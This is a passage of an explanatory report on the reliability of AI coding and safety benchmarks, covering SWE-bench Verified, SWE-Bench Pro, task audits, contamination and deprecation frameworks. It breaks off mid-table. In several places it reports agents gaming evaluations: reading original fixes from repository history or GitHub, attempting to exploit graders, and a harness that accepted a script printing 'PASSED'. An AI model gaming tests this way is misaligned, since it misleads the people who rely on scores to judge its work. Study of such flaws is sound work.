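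A few datasets account for much of the safety figure. The auditor found major problems in 197 of 200 items in BenchmarkCards, a collection of documentation about benchmarks, and in 115 of 116 items in PrefCleanBench, which compares methods of cleaning training data. Neither is an ordinary test of a model, and without them the safety rate drops to 37%. The median safety benchmark had major problems in about 27% of its audited tasks, which is still a lot but much closer to the rates in the other fields.

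The rate of major problems also varies widely among well-known tests. GPQA Diamond had them in 5 of 198 questions, while Humanity's Last Exam had them in 137 of the 500 that the auditor read. The rate for SWE-Bench Pro was 11.6%, or 31% with minor problems included. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken.

### How far to trust the auditor

Wang and colleagues measured the auditor's accuracy by recall, the share of known problems it finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are right. They calculated both in two ways. The strict version counts a finding only if it identifies the actual cause, while the looser version also counts one that identifies a related problem in the right part of the task.

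| Comparison | Recall, strict / loose | Precision, strict / loose |
|---|---|---|
| 21 problems that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers fixed | 67% / 81% | 58% / 71% |
| 24 known problems in BixBench (biology) | 63% / 79% | 50% / 71% |
| 12 known problems in ScienceAgentBench | 83% / 92% | 41% / 52% |
| Human review of 56 major findings, static mode | – | 73% / 91% |
| Human review of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, trajectory mode | – | 92% / 96% |

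The Terminal-Bench comparison is the most convincing because the maintainers chose their repairs without seeing the audit. The precision figures in the first three rows are probably too low, because even a correct finding counts as wrong if it isn't on the list of known problems. Human reviewers fully agreed with eight of 11 findings on other Terminal-Bench tasks. The auditor also flagged both SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had used as examples of unreliable grading.

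Correcting for the auditor's strict precision of 73% would reduce the overall rate of major problems from 25.7% to about 19%. This correction is rough because the precision figure comes from only 56 findings and has a margin of about 12 points on either side. The auditor also misses real problems, and counting those would raise the rate again. A more serious limitation is that the reviewers drew the 56 findings from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of which belongs to the safety or medical groups. They therefore checked no findings from the two groups with the highest rates.

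The two modes also often disagree. On average, only 53% of the tasks flagged for a major problem in trajectory mode were also flagged for one in static mode. Some disagreement is expected because the modes use different evidence, but it means the list of bad tasks depends on how the auditor works. The auditor is also a language model, and may misread a prompt and call it ambiguous. Wang and colleagues describe their system as "a useful tool, not an oracle" and have published the evidence for each finding so others can dispute it.

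### Scores without the faulty tasks

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards after removing the tasks that the trajectory audit had flagged. These are the results for the top entry on two of them:

| Leaderboard | All tasks | Without major problems | Without major or minor problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.2% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 82.2% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

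Both leaders kept their places under the broader rule. Further down the SWE-bench Verified table, one system rose eight places and another fell eight. The systems originally ranked between about fifth and fifteenth were only two points apart, so a handful of tasks could reorder them.

Scores could also rise because the trajectory auditor can see which tasks agents failed, and removing failed tasks raises the average. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, so it wasn't just listing failures. But hard tasks often have long, complicated instructions, which give an auditor more to object to, so some of the increase may come from removing tasks that were sound but difficult. One way to test this would be to remove the same number of unflagged tasks with similar failure rates and see whether the ranking changes as much.

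If the audit is broadly right, the top systems have less room to improve on SWE-bench Verified than their full scores imply. With all tasks included, the top five systems scored between 76.8% and 79.2%, which looks like stagnation with a fifth of the test unsolved. Without the flagged tasks, the top five scored between 88.3% and 90.8%. The gap between first and fifth hardly changed, but the leader's room for improvement shrank from 21 points to 9.

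## How did two standard coding tests lose their endorsement?

OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix similar faults in an earlier test. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in July.

### From bug reports to SWE-bench Verified

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues at Princeton released SWE-bench in October 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django. Each task began as a bug report or request on GitHub, called an issue. A programmer later resolved it with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The agent gets the issue's text and the code from before the change, and has to write its own fix.

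The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set comes from the original pull request, and its tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the original fix, and catches changes that break something else. An agent gets credit only if every test passes. This makes grading automatic. But the programmers wrote the first set to confirm one particular fix, so other good fixes may fail it.

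Few people paid attention to SWE-bench until the start-up Cognition launched its coding agent, Devin. According to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, Cognition emailed Yang two weeks before the launch to say it had "a good number", and the launch set off a race between developers.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could act autonomously, but found that some tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires the fixed program to display a warning with exact wording. The report doesn't mention a warning, and the programmers chose the wording in a discussion that the agent can't read.

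OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 random tasks, three to a task. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. A 2 or 3 from any one reviewer was enough to remove a task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and removed 68.3% in all, which left about 540. OpenAI and the SWE-bench authors kept 500 of those. They included as many long tasks as they could, but only 45 would take an experienced programmer more than an hour.

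GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. A larger share of easy tasks could explain part of that increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI warned even then that models had probably seen the public code in training.

### A standard with different numbers of tasks

SWE-bench Verified's original authors and a leading developer both supported it, and it soon became a regular part of release reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* calls it the long-time gold standard, on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competed for small leads.

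Some of these developers ran fewer than the full 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because some tasks did not run reliably on their computers. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357 successes. On all 500 tasks, the score could have been from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on the results of the 23 missing tasks.

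The real effect was probably much smaller. Epoch AI, a research organization, leaves out 16 tasks and calculates that doing so would change one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. But by early 2026 the leading models' scores differed by amounts that small. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points less than Opus 4.5. On a 500-task test, 0.1 points is half a task, so the difference can only come from averaging several runs.

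### The first audit

After the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI examined whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. Its audit, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

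| Problem | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

A narrow test requires a detail of the original fix that other correct fixes may not share. One example comes from Pylint, a package that includes a tool for drawing diagrams of Python programs. A user wanted the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes programmers write to state what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. An agent that does the same job with a differently named function fails with an import error before the grader checks any diagrams.

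A wide test checks for work that the agent wasn't asked to do. For example, a user of the algebra program SymPy reported that its function for solving equations involving remainders sometimes missed the solution x = 0. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other problems, and the hidden tests cover all three. The agent is told about only the missing solution, so it can fix that and still fail the tests.

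The audit found flaws in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, but that figure is the share of audited tasks. If nobody could pass any of the 82, the maximum score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the leader. The SWE-bench authors put the maximum at 87% to 95%, according to Latent Space, which implies that between 25 and 65 tasks are impossible. Both the audit and this estimate could be right if some of the flawed tasks are passable, and OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible".

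### What an audit of failures leaves out

OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The tests for those tasks are evidently possible to pass, but some may be too easy. METR (2026) asked maintainers of such projects to judge solutions by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Unlike human programmers, the agents could not revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on their ability.

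Strict tests are also more common than OpenAI's count suggests, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), a study of the whole benchmark. The study gave two language models only the issue and the hidden tests for each task, and asked whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. It counted a task as flawed only if both models answered yes. On tasks with known faults or a clean record, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%.

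Those accuracy figures come from clear-cut cases, and the two judge models agreed less often on the full benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu therefore also had a model loosen the unfair tests, then regraded 2,186 failed fixes from the 30 best systems on the leaderboard. This time, 61% passed, enough to raise some scores by 12 points. Some of those fixes may still have been wrong, since 29% of failed fixes also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged.

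Strict tests can therefore make a score on SWE-bench Verified too low, and weak tests can make it too high. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 systems. All 30 systems changed rank.

### What the models remembered

Dropping the 82 flawed tasks and keeping the other 418 would not have addressed OpenAI's other complaint, contamination. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled Django adding this setting around version 4.1.

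Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Memory may not account for all 31. Aggarwal and Hu found a few tasks with seemingly arbitrary requirements that nearly every top system met, so agents can often guess what a programmer would have chosen.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the issue, the original fix and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to elicit task-specific information from the other model. Another model rated each reply for signs of contamination. Replies with strong signs were checked again to see whether GPT-5 had revealed too much, and people reviewed the published examples.

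Gemini received only a task's identification code, which includes the number of the original pull request, and reproduced the Django fix for usernames that end in a line break. Claude repeated a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that Django should not query its database when the username is missing, and wrote the exact lines of the original fix. This example is the weakest, because stopping early when there is no username is the obvious solution, but GPT-5.2 also checked for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.

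These examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers. They are much weaker evidence about how far contamination raised scores. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, so the number might be 5 or 300. It chose models without extended reasoning and acknowledged that they probably differed in ability. A model may also recall a fix under persistent questioning without using it when it works on the task. OpenAI reported that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but published no figures for this. (The item-by-item estimates in *BenchChecker* do support the claim for closed models.)

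### The switch to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro until something better was available. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests for AI developers, had released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects, and some of the problems would take a professional hours or days. The paper calls the tasks "human-verified" and the benchmark "contamination-resistant". Every model tested in the paper solved fewer than 45% of the tasks. The public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. To make up for vague issues, people added written requirements and a description of the functions to create.

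Scale AI used the SWE-bench name without Yang's blessing, but he praised the benchmark. OpenAI recommended it because the tasks were harder and more varied, and because OpenAI's contamination probe found fewer and milder cases. In that probe, no model reproduced a complete fix. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told Latent Space that the field should expect to outgrow this benchmark too. OpenAI retracted the recommendation after four and a half months.

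The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, an independent programmer who had checked 100 random tasks with Claude's help urged people not to switch to it. The most common problem in that sample was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer because they dated from a time when the project's code mistakenly treated "is not one of" as "is one of".

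The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro in April 2026. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares its results with those published by developers. CAIS ran every model with Terminus-2, a simple command-line harness, and also ran OpenAI's models with Codex, the company's coding tool.

| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS, Codex | CAIS, Terminus-2 |
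|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro in the developers' figures, but Claude led by 6.2 points when both models used the same simple harness. A buyer could therefore have chosen either model based on a correctly reported score.

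CAIS also found that agents could look up the answers. The test environment contained the project's later history, including the original fix, and agents could find fixed code on GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked the GitHub addresses, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the answers. In May, VentureBeat reported that Datacurve, the company behind the rival test DeepSWE, had caught Claude models reading the fix from this history.

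SWE-Bench Pro lost its first important user because of these leaks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had included a set of the harder tasks in the coding agent index it launched in May. The version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that it replaced them with DeepSWE in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the change raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, past Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. If the index weighted its three tests equally then, as it does now, the 11-point rise means that Codex, which scored 31 on the old test, scored about 64 on the new one.

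### The second audit

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified had taken six months to rise 6 points. OpenAI first ran an automatic filter over the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and the filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers assessed each task, and OpenAI sent disagreements for further investigation.

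The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. OpenAI's figure of about 30% lies between the two. Both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so neither could find faults in the 445 that the filter had passed.

Some tests were too strict and some prompts left out requirements. SWE-bench Verified had the same two faults under different names. Other prompts were misleading. In one Open Library task, the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. The fourth category was tests that checked too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

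### How a model can pass broken tasks

A model can score 80.3% on a test with about 30% broken tasks because some broken tasks can still be passed. On 731 tasks, 80.3% is 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105.

Some of these passes occurred because the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can succeed. The engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, or about 69. Even if the model passed all of those and every sound task, it would still have needed 36 passes on tasks with some other main fault. Based on the agents' review, it would have needed 26.

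An agent can pass a strict test by guessing, remembering or copying what the original programmer did. Copying works best, since the hidden tests were made to accept the original fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best systems passed an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had flagged as too strict.

The scale of the copying became clear in October, when Scale AI and Reflection AI published a revised benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, and the 114 it lost were worth 15.6 points on the 731-task test. A separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, found that blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Nobody has shown that the 80.3% score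 involved copying, but losses this large could explain much of what is puzzling about it.

The model's success rate on sound tasks depends heavily on how many broken tasks it passed:

| Share of broken tasks passed | Success on sound tasks if 200 are broken | Success on sound tasks if 249 are broken |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 70% |
| 75% | 82% | 83% |
| 50% | 92% | 96% |

The same published score could therefore come from a model that fails nearly a third of properly designed tasks or from one that fails hardly any.

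### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI's fullest answer to the criticism was the revised benchmark. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, so about two-thirds changed in some way. Of these changes, 247 mainly concerned the grading software or the test environment, and another 21 were miscellaneous. The remaining 212 tasks, 29% of the benchmark, had faults in their instructions or tests, or gave away part of the solution. That 29%, rather than the two-thirds, is the figure to compare with OpenAI's 30%. The two teams used different categories and may have picked out different tasks, but Scale AI's own repairs support OpenAI's estimate of the size of the problem.

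Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original fix wrote a solution from the new text, and the team kept the change only if that solution passed. The new harness blocks agents' internet access except for the connection to the model. It also grades each fix in a fresh copy of the environment. Previously, an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and receive full marks.

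Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the new version, failing four of its 642 tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2%. The best models have almost no room to improve on the full set, but scores vary more on a selection of 51 hard tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%. Dan and colleagues used failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find faulty tasks, which may have favoured those two models slightly.

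### Who still uses the tests, and what has replaced them

OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores, but the benchmark remains in use. The leaderboard is open, and in June 2026 the SWE-bench website still recommended its 500 tasks for "reliable evaluation". Epoch AI labels the test "Flawed" but continues to publish results for it.

Developers also kept reporting SWE-Bench Pro scores after OpenAI retracted its endorsement. In August, the release report *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) included one, which the model's developers obtained in an environment they had modified so that agents could not read the fixes. They also reported a score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a 300-task extension to nine programming languages. In October, Dan and colleagues still described SWE-Bench Pro scores as widely reported in model releases.

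In July, OpenAI called for new tests written by experienced developers but did not name a successor. Several groups had already made new tests. The SWE-bench team released CodeClash in November 2025, in which agents maintain competing programs over several rounds, and ProgramBench in May 2026, in which they write a program from scratch. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, but an attempt uses 27 million tokens on average, and the best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. Agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of attempts.

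DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks in five languages, came closest to becoming the new standard. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to audit both benchmarks' tests, and the model accepted those for 110 of DeepSWE's tasks (97%) and 461 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 (63%). But two models scored 13 to 16 points lower on altered versions of DeepSWE's tasks, and in October Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with Cognition's FrontierCode.

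In early December, the Artificial Analysis index consisted of three equally weighted tests: FrontierCode, the command-line test Terminal-Bench, and a set of questions about existing code. FrontierCode has 132 unpublished tasks and grades a change on whether a maintainer would accept it, which addresses METR's objection to relying on hidden tests alone. A fix scores zero if it fails an essential check or if the agent looked up the original solution. Part of the grading depends on a language model's judgment. No coding test has yet become as widely accepted as SWE-bench Verified was, and the index has changed its main test of code-writing three times since May.

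### OpenAI as author, user and competitor

OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified and competed on it. It also relied on the scores for decisions under its safety framework, so it needed them to be accurate. Its February announcement is more believable because it was admitting faults in its own work. Olivia Watkins, who works on evaluations at OpenAI, told Latent Space that such faults are much easier to find by comparing a test with a strong agent's best attempt, and that no agent in 2024 was strong enough.

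As a competitor, OpenAI had something to gain from both withdrawals. Willison noted that its best model was sixth on the SWE-bench team's own leaderboard in early 2026, and several Chinese models were in the top ten. The Decoder suggested a strategic motive, because contamination can make rivals look better, especially those with open models. But OpenAI recommended a replacement test on which it also trailed, and it published evidence of contamination in its own model.

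The July retraction came in the same week as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI had good reason to want SWE-Bench Pro dropped, because GPT-5.5 had done far worse on it than on the other tests in the Artificial Analysis index.

OpenAI's audits have outside support. Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro three weeks earlier, Scale AI later repaired or removed hundreds of tasks, and the university researchers Aggarwal and Hu found strict tests in both benchmarks. The contamination probe has less outside support, and OpenAI could strengthen it by publishing the results for all 500 tasks. OpenAI also chose which benchmarks to audit and when, and a company has little incentive to look for faults in a test it is winning. Cognition now has a similar conflict of interest because it makes FrontierCode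 and sells Devin.

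## Who can revoke a benchmark's standing, and why do old tests persist?

No authority makes a benchmark canonical, so none can revoke that status. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, but it doesn't own the test, and the leaderboard stayed open. Benchmark authors control the official copy of the files, model developers choose what to include in their release reports, and leaderboard operators run the rankings. Conferences can reject papers, and governments can decide what counts as evidence that a company has complied with the law.

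### What each party can do

Authors can take their files down and ask people to stop using them, as happened with Tiny Images, but they don't always say why. Longjohn and colleagues name three datasets that disappeared without explanation: MS-Celeb-1M (photographs of faces), Duke MTMC (surveillance video) and HRT Transgender (videos of people undergoing hormone therapy). Researchers then can't tell whether the problem was legal, ethical or technical, or whether earlier results still hold. Authors also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

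A developer can stop reporting a test and publicly explain why, as OpenAI did in February 2026. This is unusual, because a developer can also just leave the test out of its next results table. Readers then have to guess whether the developer stopped trusting the test or scored badly on it.

Leaderboard operators can change the tests behind a ranking or close the ranking, and Hugging Face has done both with its Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, staff had found published scores nearly impossible to reproduce, so they started the leaderboard to run every model in exactly the same way. In 2024, when models were approaching human-level results on the popular tests, Hugging Face switched to tests that were harder and less easy to game (*Challenging Human-Level Models*). The six tests in use from June 2024, listed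 on Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page, include MMLU-Pro but not MMLU.

The leaderboard closed the following year, after evaluating more than 11,000 models. In March 2025, burtenshaw wrote on the site that it was "completed, retired, dead, 'ascended to a higher plane'" and recommended several community leaderboards instead, arguing that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company. The first recommendation was Chatbot Arena, which Singh and colleagues criticised a month later in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. One user replied angrily to burtenshaw's post that the alternatives ranked mainly the big providers' models, so independent developers had lost the place to compare their own. The user wanted Hugging Face to change the tests every few months instead of closing the ranking.

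Hugging Face closed its Open LLM Leaderboard, but developers still report scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two of the tests it used. The *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* keeps the results from the leaderboard's first version.

An independent evaluator can attach a warning to a test it doesn't own. Epoch AI marks SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" at the top of its page on the test, above scores from its own runs. The page still includes an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, but it doesn't explain the label. "Flawed" could refer to broken tasks (which mostly lower scores on this test), contamination (which raises them), or both.

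Conferences have some power over academic work. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, tells authors in its code of ethics to avoid datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them. This rule doesn't cover tests that are merely saturated or full of errors. Conferences also don't control release reports, which companies publish themselves.

### A proposed procedure for deprecation

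Researchers have tried to replace these scattered decisions with a common procedure. *A framework for deprecating datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) proposed standard reports for withdrawn datasets and a central place to keep them, along with a timetable, a way to appeal and checks when researchers submit papers. In 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues built on this framework with rules specifically for benchmarks.

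They argue that benchmarks are easier to deprecate than datasets in general. If a model learned from a withdrawn dataset, its developer has to train it again on something else. Language models don't have to train on a benchmark to take it, so an evaluator can run the replacement on existing models straight away. (This works only while those models are still available.)

They list seven grounds for deprecating a benchmark and suggest full or partial deprecation for most of them. Partial deprecation keeps the sound parts of the benchmark and repairs or drops the rest.

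| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best scores are close to the ceiling | None given |
| Contamination | Models have memorised items or answers | Partial may be enough |
| Statistical bias | Unbalanced answers reward a crude strategy | Partial may be enough |
| High annotation error rate | Too many stored answers or labels are wrong | Depends on how many |
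| Task obsolescence | The task is solved or no longer matters | Usually full |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test simplifies the task in a way that no longer fits | Usually full |
| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed their meaning | None given |

On a fault-detection test with 95 normal samples and five faulty ones, a program that answered "normal" every time would score 95% without finding any faults. Adding faulty samples would correct this statistical bias, but an invalidated assumption is harder to repair. For example, the Needle-in-a-Haystack test hides a single fact in a long text and asks the model to find it, but a model that searches a company's documents usually has to find several facts and reason about them together.

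San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds. They compare their criteria to case law, in which precedents build up over time. This is sensible for a new field, but it leaves the hardest disputes open. When about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks turned out to be broken, OpenAI stopped recommending the test and Scale AI repaired it, and the error criterion could justify either response. The suggested remedy for contamination is to remove the leaked items, but an author has to know which ones leaked, and if the whole test is public, all of them may have.

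The procedure has three phases:

- **Assessment.** The authors or an outside body regularly check scores, published criticism and users' complaints against the criteria. When an outside body does this, it should consult the original authors and include independent experts.
- **Reporting.** A report gives the reasons and evidence, the affected version, the dates, any alternative test, and advice on how to read old scores. It should also say who may still use the test, for example for historical research.
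- **Notification.** The notice appears wherever the authors first published the benchmark, and catalogues mark the entry, much as journals mark retracted articles. Users whose important systems depend on the scores get a direct message.

Anyone who disagrees with a deprecation can appeal. The body must name a contact person, set a deadline for its answer and consider partial deprecation as an alternative. San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented safety institute that lists a university's test of chemical weapons knowledge as unfit, and tells the university only afterwards because the matter is urgent. The university appeals and says it can fix the flaws. It adds the new sources and compounds that the institute asks for, and the institute changes its notice to point to the new version.

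In another of their scenarios, the university has run out of money and nobody replies to the institute's request. The institute waits for a set period and then deprecates the test on its own. Many old benchmarks are probably in this position, because research grants end and students move on.

They also wrote a sample report for the original SWE-bench, which lists real faults but uses fictional dates. It announces the deprecation in May 2025, makes it effective in November and recommends SWE-bench Verified as the replacement. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified three months after the fictional effective date. A deprecation notice can go out of date, so whoever issues one would have to keep checking the test it recommends.

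### A European list of unfit tests

San Joaquin and colleagues want governments to keep lists of deprecated benchmarks, using the European Union as their example. The AI Office would review the tests developers commonly use for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. It would read model cards, follow the research, test models directly or consult experts. It would then notify national authorities, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their documents by a deadline. The Office could leave less urgent areas to accredited outsiders.

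They derive this role from Articles 15 and 51 of the AI Act, which cover encouraging and supplementing benchmarks but not removing them. They could easily defend publishing advice, but they would probably need a firmer legal basis to force companies to rewrite their model cards.

San Joaquin and colleagues go further and suggest that authorities could speed up the retirement of old benchmarks by keeping models off the market if their developers tested them on deprecated ones. That seems too blunt. A developer might run an old test alongside five good ones to compare its new model with earlier models, and a ban would punish it for publishing extra information. It would be better for authorities to let the developer report the old score but not count it as evidence of safety.

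Companies might also try to exploit such a list. If a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge triggers expensive safeguards, a company whose model scores highly has a reason to get that test onto the list. The Office would need to be as suspicious of requests to remove a test as of requests to keep one. San Joaquin and colleagues insist on verifiable evidence for every entry, which would help the Office judge both kinds of request.

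It is unclear whether any authority has adopted the framework. In February, OpenAI announced the best-known withdrawal since the framework was published, and followed the framework only in part. OpenAI gave reasons, evidence and an alternative, but it acted alone and the withdrawal took effect immediately.

### Why old tests stay in use

People can keep using a retired test even when everybody knows its faults. San Joaquin and colleagues give several reasons, of which comparability is the most respectable. A developer that has reported the same test for five models can show their progress on a single chart. To switch, it must rerun the old models on the new test or start a new chart with only one result.

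People also have reasons to keep an old test. Its creators have a reputation to protect, and companies have built software around its files. A company that scored well on the test may undermine its own earlier claims by dropping it. Nobody has a duty to check whether a popular benchmark still works, so people keep using it by default.

Even neutral organisations with reasonable selection criteria can help popular tests stay popular. Epoch AI says it began its benchmarking with GPQA Diamond and a set of hard mathematics problems, partly because they were convenient to run and researchers already used them often. Among tests that others run, it gives priority to those that people refer to widely.

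Copies of a dataset also make it harder to withdraw. *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people, including MS-Celeb-1M and Duke MTMC. Withdrawing these two had a limited effect because researchers kept using copies and modified versions that remained available. A modified version often has a new name, so researchers who look it up may never see the notice about the original.

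Publishing a corrected version doesn't necessarily displace the faulty one either. Longjohn and colleagues describe a 1994 dataset of German bank customers, which researchers use to test programs that predict who will repay a loan. Its documentation mixed up the codes for eight variables, so renters were labeled as homeowners, and homeowners as living rent-free. Ulrike Grömping traced the original sources and published a corrected version in 2019, but the 1994 version has still been widely used in machine learning research.

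This kind of error can survive for 25 years because it doesn't affect the score. A program that reads only the code numbers predicts just as well whatever the numbers stand for. But a researcher who tests whether the program treats renters fairly will be testing how it treats a different group of people.

### MMLU in 2026

MMLU shows how long a language-model test can last after influential users move on. Hugging Face had left it out of its ranking by June 2024. In September 2026, Desai and colleagues published a table of the tests from their sample that appeared in the release reports for 11 models:

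| Test listed | Models |
|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.4 |
| Neither | Grok 4.1, Grok 4.20 Beta, Qwen3 |

The latest of the seven MMLU entries is from February 2026, about 20 months after Hugging Face's change. But the label may cover more than one test. Some entries probably refer to MMMLU, which has the same questions translated into other languages. Google and Anthropic have listed MMMLU in recent release tables, and DeepSeek has reported MMLU-Redux, which comes from the audit of MMLU's errors by Gema, Leang and colleagues.

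A translation of MMLU keeps the original answer key, so an error in the English key is repeated in the Swahili version. MMLU-Redux marks the faulty questions so that evaluators can leave them out. MMLU-Pro has harder questions with more answer options, which lowers scores and makes models easier to tell apart. The table is therefore good evidence that the MMLU family is still in use at the frontier, but weaker evidence that developers still rely on the 2020 English test.

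Continued use of an old test is sometimes reasonable, because a test that is too easy for the largest models may still separate small ones. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend separate deprecation lists for different purposes, so MMLU could be deprecated for comparing frontier models but kept for models that run on a phone.

### How SPEC retires a test

Computer makers faced the same problem decades earlier and created organisations to handle it. One of these, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), publishes tests of processors, servers and other equipment. Its SPEC CPU suites measure how fast a computer completes a set of real programs, 43 in the 2017 version. SPEC says it usually retires a test because a newer one has replaced it or because the old one is too outdated to support, and that it normally announces the retirement months in advance.

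SPEC retired the 2017 suite in November 2026, after releasing a 2026 version. The timetable had these steps:

| Date in 2026 | What SPEC accepted for its website |
|---|---|
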